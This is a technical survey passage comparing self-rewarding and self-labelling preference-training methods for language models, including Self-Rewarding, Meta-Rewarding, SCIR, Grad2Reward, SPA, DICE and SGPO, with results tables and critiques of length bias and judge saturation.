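The open-weight judges in the DNO replication were far larger than the policies they rated. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University instead had the policy score its own responses. They argue that human ability may limit a reward model trained on human choices, and that a frozen reward model can't improve alongside the policy. A policy that is also the judge could get better at both responding and judging.

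### How the policy learns to grade itself

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of responses written and ranked by people. The first set had 3,200 prompts, each with its highest-ranked response.

The second set had 1,630 examples of judging. Open Assistant contains human rankings but no written judgments, so the group generated them with a model trained on the first set. The model wrote a short justification and a score for each response, and the group kept a judgment only if the scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking. They also discarded some of the judgments with a score of 4, because the model gave that score so often.

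Supervised training on both sets produced the starting policy. Each self-judged round then went like this:

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model that stayed fixed, wrote new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy scored each response three times, and the group averaged the scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, unless they tied.
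5. The policy trained on the pairs with DPO, and the updated policy did both the writing and the scoring in the next round.

The scoring prompt adds up points as DNO's does, but it has five instead of six, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The wording of this prompt made a large difference. The model trained only on example responses agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on 26.6% with a prompt that described five levels of quality and asked it to pick one. Agreement that far below half probably means that many pairs received equal scores.

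Two outside models had smaller roles, though neither labelled any training pairs. Llama 2-Chat generated the prompts, although Yuan and colleagues also showed that the policy could generate them itself. They used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare the responses of successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts, which helped them decide when to stop training.

### Results over the first rounds

| Model | Raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Average length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings (%) | MT-Bench |
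|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example responses only | – | – | 65.1 | 6.85 |
| Starting policy, trained on responses and judgments | 9.94 | 1,092 | 78.7 | 6.78 |
| After one self-judged round | 15.38 | 1,552 | 80.4 | 7.01 |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.44 | 2,552 | 81.7 | 7.25 |

The policy judged its own responses in only two rounds; the three iterations that Yuan and colleagues report include the supervised stage. The conference version of the paper added one more round, which raised the win rate to 22.97%. The gains over the three rounds were 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, and Yuan and colleagues expect them to disappear with further rounds.

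These win rates are not corrected for length. The average response more than doubled in length over two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the win rates. They also compared 50 responses from each model with the supervised baseline's, without knowing which model wrote each one, and the later models had the larger advantage. This is some evidence of a real improvement, although the researchers were judging their own models.

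Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

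### Does the judge improve with the policy?

The central claim of *Self-Rewarding Language Models* is that the policy becomes a better judge as it trains, so each round's labels are more accurate than the previous round's. The pairs in the self-judged rounds contain ordinary responses and no examples of judging, so any improvement in judging must be indirect. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading a response is another instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading.

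Their measurements support this only weakly. Agreement with human rankings rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of those came from the seed judgments, which the group had filtered using human rankings. The two self-judged rounds added 1.7 and 1.3 points. The test set has only about 190 prompts, or roughly 500 pairs, so the standard error of each figure is almost two points. The rank correlation with people also rose, from 0.279 to 0.349, which makes a small improvement more believable.

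The method therefore collects human preferences only at the start. It uses 1,630 judging examples, far less human data than a typical reward model takes. Yuan and colleagues add that these examples help but aren't strictly necessary, because a model trained to follow instructions can already grade to some extent.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* tested only one model, with 70 billion parameters, so its results couldn't show whether a weaker model could judge itself. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, followed the same recipe with Mistral 7B. Over three self-judged rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate went from 10.65% to 10.74%. As a judge, it picked the better response in about 50% of the RewardBench pairs it didn't rate equally, which is no better than guessing.

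Zhou and colleagues also tried Mistral 7B Instruct, which was right about 60% of the time. Its raw win rate rose from 16.14% to 28.44%, much like the original result. But its responses almost doubled in length, and its length-controlled win rate rose only from 23.52% to 24.01%. This makes the lack of a length correction in the 70B experiment more concerning.

The five-point scale is also a problem because, as responses improve, more of them score close to 5 and the judge can no longer separate them. Suppose a policy scores each of its four responses three times, giving eleven 5s and one 4. The response with the 4 becomes the rejected one because it averages 4.67 while the others average 5. The label then depends on a single score, which might have been different if the policy had sampled it again.

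Yuan and colleagues' data may show the start of this. Their first self-judged round produced 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 prompts and the second produced 6,942 from about 15,000, so the share of prompts that yielded a pair fell from 79% to 46%. More ties could explain the fall, but the group did not report how many there were.

### Training the judge as well: Meta-Rewarding

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by a group that again included Meta researchers, argues that self-rewarding trains the policy to answer but not to judge. The group added a third role for the model, the *meta-judge*, which compares two of the model's own judgments of the same response and picks the more accurate one. The preferred and rejected judgments then form a preference pair for DPO, as two responses would.

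"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' seed judgments, so human rankings again shaped the first judge. In each round the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every response 11 times, making about 385,000 judgments. Averaging each response's 11 scores breaks many of the ties that a five-point scale produces.

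For each prompt, the group trained the judge using the response whose 11 scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge compared the 11 judgments of that response in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The group then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results to score each judgment, and paired the highest-scoring judgment with the lowest-scoring one.

They also changed how the responses themselves were paired, to stop them from growing longer. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt. A parameter $\rho$ sets how wide a band of scores counts as equally good:

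$$\text{top band} = \big[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big]$$

The chosen response is the shortest in the top band, and the rejected response is the longest in the matching bottom band. If the scores run from 3.0 to 4.6 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the top band starts at 3.96 and the bottom band ends at 3.64. A short response scoring 4.0 would then be chosen over a long one scoring 4.6.

For comparison, the group ran the ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same kind of length control but no meta-judge. The next table shows each model's LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its agreement with human rankings of Open Assistant responses.

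| Stage | LC win rate, self-rewarding (%) | LC win rate, with meta-judge (%) | Human agreement, self-rewarding (%) | Human agreement, with meta-judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the seed judgments | 25.47 | 25.47 | 63.20 | 63.20 |
| Round 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 | 63.04 | 57.73 |
| Round 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 | 64.14 | 66.64 |
| Round 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 | 60.23 | 63.35 |
| Round 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 | 61.48 | 62.96 |

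Even the plain self-rewarding loop gained ten points with this model, although it had gained almost nothing with Mistral 7B. The two models are about the same size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. Llama 3 8B Instruct started out stronger, partly because Meta had already put it through preference training. The length control probably helped too.

The meta-judge's contribution is harder to establish. The method with the meta-judge led the one without it by 0.6 points after three rounds and by four points after the fourth, but the group trained the judge only in the first two rounds. They also used different values of $\rho$ for the two methods in the last round. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus two points.

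The human agreement results count against the claim that the judge improves with the policy. With the meta-judge, agreement peaked in the second round and then fell back to roughly where it had started, while the win rate kept rising. The group suspects that the judge had adapted to the model's own responses and so did worse on the human-written ones in the test. On pairs of model-written responses that the judge had selected, its agreement with a GPT-4 model rose from 61.7% to 64.5%. But the plain self-rewarding model reached 64.4% with no training as a judge beyond the seed judgments.

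The meta-judge was also biased. After one round of training, it picked the judgment with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When two judgments gave the same score, it picked the first one shown 88% of the time, up from 48%. Because the meta-judge favored higher scores, the judge learned to give them, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. This brought back the saturation that the extra judgments were meant to relieve. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists this among the method's main limitations.

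Still, the policy did well as a judge compared with external ones. SPPO, which starts from the same Llama model and uses PairRM, reached an LC win rate of 38.77%, against 39.44% for Meta-Rewarding. The Meta-Rewarding group also tried Starling-RM-34B, a reward model four times the policy's size, as the judge in the first round. This gave an LC win rate of 24.63%, compared with 27.85% when the model judged itself. The group suspects the larger judge's preference for long answers was responsible.

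### Two judges inside one model

Zhou and colleagues attributed the failure of self-rewarding with Mistral 7B to conflicting preferences within the model. A policy trained with DPO can compare two responses by answering a judging prompt or by using its implicit reward, which is higher for the response that training has made more probable. The two methods disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round.

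Two unrelated judges would produce the same result. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 48% of pairs. When they agree, they are right 69% of the time, so keeping only those pairs gives more accurate labels. This improvement depends on the errors being independent, because two judges that both favor long answers can agree and still be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues built their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), on this idea. At each training step, both judges compare two unlabelled responses, and the policy trains on the pair with DPO only if the judges agree. When one judge is more than 70% confident, a second loss moves the other towards that judge's answer. The prompted judge averages its answers over four prompts, which include both orders of the responses, and a penalty offsets its bias towards longer responses.

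| Starting model | Judge | LC win rate at start (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | itself, prompted | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Mistral 7B | Skywork reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | itself, SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | itself, prompted | 23.52 | 26.74 | 24.82 | 24.01 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | itself, SCIR | 22.06 | 28.81 | 34.83 | 35.02 |

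Implicit reward alone took Mistral 7B to 14.15%, so the combination did better than either judge separately. It also beat an external reward model by nine points, but the two methods also differed in when the pairs were labelled. The Skywork model labelled all the pairs before each round of training, while SCIR labelled them during training with the latest version of the policy.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round with parts of the method removed. The full method gained 6.4 points in that round. Removing the loss that pulls the judges together reduced the gain by 2.2 points, and removing the rule that they must agree reduced it by 2.5. More than half of the gain remained in each case, but no run removed both parts.

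The result is an encouraging reply to the objection about size. A 7-billion-parameter model that couldn't improve with its own prompted judgments did improve when the training used them more carefully, although it still started with 2,000 examples of how to judge.

### What the 2026 theory covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that a self-rewarding loop can stabilise even if it starts from a poor model. Their proof concerns a different reward from the one that Yuan and colleagues used. The policy doesn't read a judging prompt or write a verdict. A response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy already gives it:

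$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Substituting this into the exact solution behind DPO, with the current policy as the reference, shows what one ideal round does:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Each round shifts probability toward the responses that were already most probable. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\beta = 1$. The update squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A second round gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The order never changes, so if the most probable response is wrong, the ideal update makes it even more probable.

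Fu and colleagues measure a policy's uncertainty with a *condition number*, $\kappa_t$, which is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the policy's top response. If that probability is 0.01 for every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 100. They first show that a single round can fail when $\kappa_0$ is large. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which the updated policy gives its top response a probability of one half or less is at least on the order of

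$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent.

Their main theorem covers $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

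The theorem requires that the model can represent the ideal update and that $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The top response to every prompt must have a probability of at least $c$ in every round, and its log-probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least $\gamma$.

The second term depends on the starting model through $\kappa_0$ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If $n$ is 10,000 and $c$ is 0.01, each further round divides the term by about 3.3. With $\kappa_0 = 100$, it falls from 0.1 after one round to 0.03 after two and 0.009 after three, while the first term stays at 0.1.

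Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, but their bound supports a weaker conclusion. The constant $c$ is the lowest top-response probability over all rounds, including the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the one that remains, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound, ignoring the omitted constants and logarithms. A starting model with very low confidence also makes $c$ small, so it still affects the first term in every round.

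In this theorem, a policy succeeds if it is confident in its own top response, whether or not that response is correct or humans prefer it. A policy that assigned 99% probability to a false answer for every prompt would succeed.

Unlike this reward, a prompted judge can prefer a response that the policy seldom writes. Self-judging could therefore change which response the policy writes most often, a possibility the theorem doesn't cover. It remains open whether prompted verdicts are accurate, whether they improve over the rounds, and whether their biases grow. Fu and colleagues point out that Yuan and colleagues' gains levelled off, as they would under exponential decay, but saturating scores would produce the same pattern.

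They defend their choice of reward by citing experiments in which log-probability beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. This is plausible where the policy's most common answer is usually correct, because giving that answer more often then raises accuracy.

### A small judge with a list of criteria

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested self-judging on open-ended questions in medicine and science with a policy of only 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment tests whether a small model can judge well enough to train itself. It can't test Yuan and colleagues' central claim, because the judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy and doesn't improve during training.

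The method uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. For each question, the policy writes eight responses, and training rewards the ones that score above the group's average. Each question has a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are each worth a number of points. The judge reads the question, a response and one criterion, and answers true or false.

Ordinary training would give every token in a response the same credit for that verdict. Grad2Reward divides the credit according to how much each token influenced the judge. It takes the gradient $g_t$ of the verdict's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$, the vector that represents the token inside the judge. The token's share of the reward is then

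$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(g_t^\top e_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(g_k^\top e_k/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how evenly the credit spreads. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, this raised the 1.5B policy's score to 44.5, compared with 39.5 when all tokens shared the credit equally.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues then replaced the judge while keeping the same policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded the finished policies against the rubrics.

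| Judge in training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, starting policy | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Itself, 1.5B | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

When the policy judged itself, it gained about 94% as much as it did with the 30B judge. The 30B judge may also have had an advantage, because a Qwen3 model of the same size graded the results. Using a judge 20 times as large as the policy added less than one point on average.

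The rubrics probably explain much of this. One example criterion in the judging prompt is that the response tells an unconscious person to go to hospital. A small model can check for that without medical knowledge, because the criterion already contains it. Yuan and colleagues' judge had to determine what a good answer would include.

The rubrics come with the four datasets, and neither the policy nor the judge wrote them. Those in ResearchQA are based on published survey articles. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't say who or what wrote the others, so a stronger model could have supplied some of them. The judge sees no reference answers. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can do without a stronger judge when someone else has already specified what each answer should contain.

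Meeting the criteria also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, a policy trained on RaR-Science scored 26.1%, about the same as guessing. Zhang, Lu and colleagues print a trained policy's advice on malaria tablets as an example of accurate guidance. The policy first writes that chloroquine doesn't work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the two parasites it lists as the main causes of malaria, and later that chloroquine works against most strains of the disease.

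## Reading preferences from the model's own probabilities: Spread Preference Annotation

Zhou and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, prompted to judge responses, did no better than guessing. But once a model has been trained with DPO, anyone who can run it can compute an implicit reward from its probabilities, without a judging prompt. Kim and colleagues' Spread Preference Annotation (SPA) trains a policy on a small set of labelled pairs, then uses the policy's implicit reward to label a much larger set of its own responses.

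### Labelling by change in probability

Spread Preference Annotation used Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat conversations, as its main policy. The policy was first trained with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, about 3.3% of the dataset. Three more rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts without labels. In each round, the policy wrote two responses per prompt, and the one with the higher implicit reward became the chosen response.

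SPA uses two reference models. For labelling, it always compares the current policy with the initial model, which had no preference training. For the DPO update, it uses the policy from the start of the round.

Suppose the policy writes a short response and a long one, and $\beta$ is 0.1:

| Response | Log-probability, initial model | Log-probability, current policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
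| Short | −40 | −39 | +1 | 0.1 |
| Long | −90 | −86 | +4 | 0.4 |

The current policy is $e^{47}$ times more likely to write the short response, mainly because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. But the long response has the higher implicit reward, because its probability has risen about 55-fold from the initial model, while the short one's has risen 2.7-fold. The difference in implicit reward is 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% chance that the long response is better. SPA labels the long response as chosen, as it would if the chance were 99%.

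Subtracting the initial log-probability removes whatever made a response likely before preference training, such as brevity or common phrasing. The remainder reflects what the policy has learned from preference pairs.

### What an ideal round would do

The exact solution behind DPO shows what such labels can teach. With the implicit reward as the reward, the current policy $\pi_t$ as the training reference and the same $\beta$, the best new policy is

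$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the example, the changes of +1 and +4 would become +2 and +8, apart from a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. An ideal round therefore moves the policy further in the direction it has already taken, without adding new preferences. This also strengthens any bias in the seed labels, such as a slight preference for long answers. The first ideal round would produce the same policy as ideal DPO on the seed pairs with $\beta$ halved.

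Real training differs from this ideal because two thousand pairs cover few of the situations a policy encounters, and fresh prompts can extend the same preferences to new kinds of text. Kim and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 in their main runs, so their results don't show whether a lower value in the seed stage would have produced some of the gain.

### Handling doubtful labels

Because the policy labels its own data, some labels will be wrong. SPA looks for them during training, using the probability $p$ that the policy assigns to a label being right. It flags the 10% of pairs with the lowest $p$ and gives them a softer loss:

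$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log(1-p), \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

This technique is called label smoothing. It pushes $p$ towards 0.9, whereas the ordinary DPO loss pushes it towards 1. When $p$ is near 0.5, the update on a flagged pair is about 20% weaker. Since SPA flags a tenth of the pairs, smoothing removes roughly 2% of the total training signal, and it never reverses a label.

The policy that checks the labels is also nearly the same model as the one that assigned them, so it may repeat the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore check with an extrapolated model. They take the logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities, and extend the change since the start of the round:

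$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\, h_\theta - \lambda\, h_{\text{ref}}$$

With $\lambda = 1/2$, a logit that has risen from 2.0 to 2.4 becomes 2.6. The extrapolated logits approximate those of a policy trained with a weaker KL penalty. Computing them takes no extra runs of the model, because the DPO loss already requires both sets of logits. Kim and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the three rounds.

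The extrapolated model is not an independent check. If extrapolation multiplied every log-ratio by 1.5, the same pairs would remain the least confident. The ranking changes only because the new probabilities must be rescaled to sum to one at each token, and the rescaling differs between responses.

The next table adds the parts of the method one at a time.

| Training | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
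|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 7.58 | 4.72 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the 2,000 seed pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
| Three self-labelled rounds, no noise handling | 14.41 | 19.91 | 6.86 |
| The same with label smoothing | 14.70 | 19.94 | 7.09 |
| The same with smoothing and extrapolation (full SPA) | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |

After the seed stage, the LC win rate rose by 6.36 points, and 85% of that gain came before any noise handling. The remaining gain of about one point could be chance. When Kim and colleagues drew three different sets of 2,000 seed pairs, the LC win rates after two rounds were 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%, a range much wider than the gain from noise handling.

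The first of those results is also higher than the 15.39% that SPA reached after three rounds. SPA's LC win rate fell in the third round, even though that round used the most prompts, while its raw win rate rose from 19.94% to 21.13%.

### Comparison with PairRM and a prompted judge

Kim and colleagues ran the same loop from the same initial model with two other judges. One was PairRM, whose developers trained it on about 500,000 comparisons. The other was a copy of the initial model, fine-tuned on the seed pairs to pick the better of two responses when prompted.

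| Judge | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward (full SPA) | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |
| PairRM | 11.87 | 9.46 | 6.98 |
| Prompted model | 9.28 | 9.18 | 6.67 |

PairRM scores slightly higher than SPA on MT-Bench, although the paper's introduction says that SPA outperforms the other judges on every metric. The comparison also favours SPA, because only its run included noise handling. Without it, SPA's lead over PairRM on LC win rate falls from 3.5 points to 2.5, and PairRM's lead on MT-Bench grows to 0.12. PairRM also ranked only two responses here, whereas in the SPPO experiments it picked the best and worst of five.

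SPA's advantage is much larger before correcting for length. It leads PairRM by 11.7 points on raw win rate, and it improves on the initial model by 16.4 points on raw win rate but only 7.8 on length-controlled win rate. The average answer grew from 901 characters to 1,802 after the seed stage and 2,749 after two rounds, even though Kim and colleagues limited the responses sampled for training to 300 tokens, which they estimate at 900 characters. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the policy, self-labelling raised the raw win rate from 25.39% to 34.84% but the length-controlled win rate only from 24.17% to 25.03%.

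*Spread Preference Annotation* also tried subtracting a length penalty from the implicit reward, as *RLHF Workflow* had done with its reward model. After two rounds, this shortened the average answer to 2,448 characters and lowered the LC win rate from 16.23% to 14.46%. On MT-Bench, full SPA raised grades on most kinds of task, but coding grades barely changed and mathematics grades fell.

### Does PairRM fall behind the policy?

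Kim and colleagues suspect that PairRM did worse because the policy's responses moved away from PairRM's training data (distribution shift), whereas the implicit reward changes with the policy. In their experiment, the two judges gave similar results after the first round, and PairRM did worse after the second.

To test this, they trained the policy from the first round for a second round with four different judges, without noise handling.

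| Judge in the second round | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy after the first round) | 10.57 | 11.89 |
| Implicit reward relative to the initial model | 15.08 | 19.56 |
| Implicit reward relative to the previous round's model | 13.73 | 17.66 |
| PairRM | 13.57 | 13.72 |
| Current probability alone | 12.83 | 12.35 |

SPA's usual judge led PairRM by 1.5 points on LC win rate, which fits the explanation. But only one of the three judges that use the up-to-date policy's probabilities clearly beat PairRM, so an up-to-date judge is not enough. The choice of reference model mattered about as much as the choice between PairRM and the implicit reward. The weakest judge, which uses current probability alone, ranks responses by the same reward that Fu and colleagues analysed in their theorem.

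Updating the prompted judge didn't help much either. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt it from the policy after the first round, the LC win rate after the second round was 9.74%, compared with 9.49% with the fixed judge. Measuring PairRM's accuracy on responses from each round would test for distribution shift more directly.

### Who supplied the seed labels

The 2,000 seed labels come from UltraFeedback, so GPT-4 supplied them, although Kim and colleagues describe them as human-annotated. ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat conversations used to fine-tune the initial model, as Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025) note in *SGPO*. SPA queries no outside model during its three rounds, but those rounds extend GPT-4's preferences to new prompts.

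SPA still saves labels. Zephyr, which was trained with offline DPO on all of UltraFeedback's labels, reached an LC win rate of 11.75% in the same evaluation, compared with SPA's 15.39%. Two thousand labels is also few enough for people to provide. But human labels might be noisier than GPT-4's, and Kim and colleagues didn't test a human-labelled seed set.

They did vary the number of seed labels. SPA's scores in the next table are from after two rounds.

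| Share of UltraFeedback's labels | Approximate number of pairs | LC win rate, DPO on the seed pairs (%) | LC win rate, SPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 500 | 7.85 | 10.36 |
| 1.7% | 1,000 | 7.68 | 12.36 |
| 3.3% | 2,000 | 9.03 | 16.23 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 11.37 | 18.52 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that SPA works with a seed set of any size, because it beat DPO at every size they tested. But the amount of outside supervision still matters a great deal. Increasing the seed set from 500 labels to 6,000 raised SPA's score by 8.2 points and DPO's by 3.5, so self-labelling made the extra labels more useful.

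Another experiment used no seed pairs. The policy was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, and the reference for labelling was its pretrained base model. The log-ratio between any two models can serve as a score, so neither model needs to have been trained with DPO. Here, the score favours responses that instruction tuning had made more probable. The LC win rate rose from 10.14% to 11.59%, the raw win rate from 6.31% to 9.79%, and the MT-Bench grade from 6.78 to 7.12.

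These gains show that the signal doesn't require explicit preference labels. But instruction tuning had already taught the policy what a good answer looks like, so it took the place of the seed data. The LC gain was also only 1.45 points, compared with the 7.2 points that SPA gained over DPO with 2,000 labels and two rounds.

### DICE: the same signal with length control

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their method, DICE, starts from a policy that has already been through DPO on the whole of UltraFeedback. In each round, the policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and the ones with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. The score is the implicit reward relative to the previous round's model, minus a penalty for length:

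$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of characters. Chen and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by searching for the value that makes chosen and rejected responses equally long on average. In the first round with Zephyr, the chosen responses were 1,031 characters longer without a penalty and 21 characters shorter with $\alpha = 0.023$. At that setting, a response with 100 extra characters needs an implicit reward 2.3 higher to rank the same.

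This penalty produced most of the first round's gain. Zephyr started at an LC win rate of 12.69%. When trained only on newly labelled pairs, it reached 13.32% without the penalty and 18.88% with it. Doubling the penalty shortened the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876 and lowered the LC win rate to 14.40%.

SPA improved without a penalty but did worse with one. The 300-token limit on SPA's training responses may explain this, since it keeps the longest responses out of the pairs. The policies also differed in that Zephyr had already trained on every label in UltraFeedback.

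DICE also replays some of the original UltraFeedback pairs, as DNO does with pairs from earlier rounds. Chen and colleagues set the replayed share to 50% for Zephyr and 10% for a Llama 3 8B policy. They compared DICE with a loop in which the same policy scored its responses through Yuan and colleagues' five-point judging prompt:

| Policy | Judge | Start: LC win rate (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
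|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Zephyr 7B | itself, prompted | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | itself, prompted | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |

With both policies, DICE's score fell by about seven points in the third round, which erased most of the earlier gain. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the fall. Their main results cover only two rounds.

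The Arena-Hard evaluation used Mistral Large 2 as the judge instead of the usual GPT-4. The Llama policy's score rose from 22.32% to 39.13% over two rounds, and Zephyr's rose from 10.17% to 18.45%. Because a judge from outside the GPT family also preferred the trained policies, it is less likely that the gains only reflected GPT-4's preferences.

Chen and colleagues also measured the quality of the labels by comparing them with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained from the same starting model on the same UltraFeedback pairs and 65.6% for an outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs. With 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about two points. Dedicated reward models did better than implicit rewards in other tests, including those by Zhang and colleagues and those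 in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models.

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that DICE improves the policy without external feedback. The new labels needed none, but GPT-4 had labelled all the pairs used in the initial DPO stage, and half of the pairs in each of Zephyr's rounds were replayed with GPT-4's labels. Chen and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, call the GPT-4-labelled pairs human preference data. Zephyr's best score over two rounds was 20.71% with replay and 18.88% without it. For the Llama policy, the difference was only 0.6 points.

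### SGPO: revisions as the chosen responses

In SGPO (Self-Generated Preference Optimization), introduced by Lee and colleagues, the policy answers a prompt and then receives a second prompt asking it to improve the answer. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. The method assumes that the revision is better, so it does not compare or score the two responses.

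The policy first has to learn how to revise. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the policy's answers to about 7,000 prompts, giving it a high-quality reference answer for each prompt and asking it to stay close to the policy's wording and not to exceed the reference in quality. They added GPT-4 Turbo's own direct answers, removed texts to which the policy assigned unusually low or high probability, and fine-tuned the policy on the remaining 11,500 to 13,100 examples.

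In the preference stage, the policy revises its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, using the dataset's chosen response as a guide. After one round, Qwen2.5 7B reached an LC win rate of 25.2%, compared with 9.2% for offline DPO on UltraFeedback. Llama 3 8B reached 20.6%, compared with 14.3% for offline DPO.

Lee and colleagues say that SGPO uses no external preference data. It doesn't train on UltraFeedback's pairs, but each guide is the chosen response from a pair, selected using GPT-4's ratings. The guides matter little, since Qwen's LC win rate was only 1.1 points lower, at 24.1%, when the policy revised without them.

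GPT-4 Turbo's rewrites probably matter much more. Lee and colleagues tried the SPIN approach on Llama 3 8B, with UltraFeedback's chosen responses as the preferred text and the initial policy's answers as the rejected text, and the LC win rate was 7.45%. It rose to 15.00% when the rejected answers came from the policy that had learned to revise, and to 20.62% when that policy's revisions also replaced the preferred text. More than half of the 13-point difference therefore appeared before any revision entered the pairs, and some of it may come simply from fine-tuning on text by GPT-4 Turbo.

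A second round, with no further training in revision, raised Llama's LC win rate to 22.4% but lowered Qwen's to 23.6%. Both raw win rates rose, Llama's by 8.3 points and Qwen's by 4.6.

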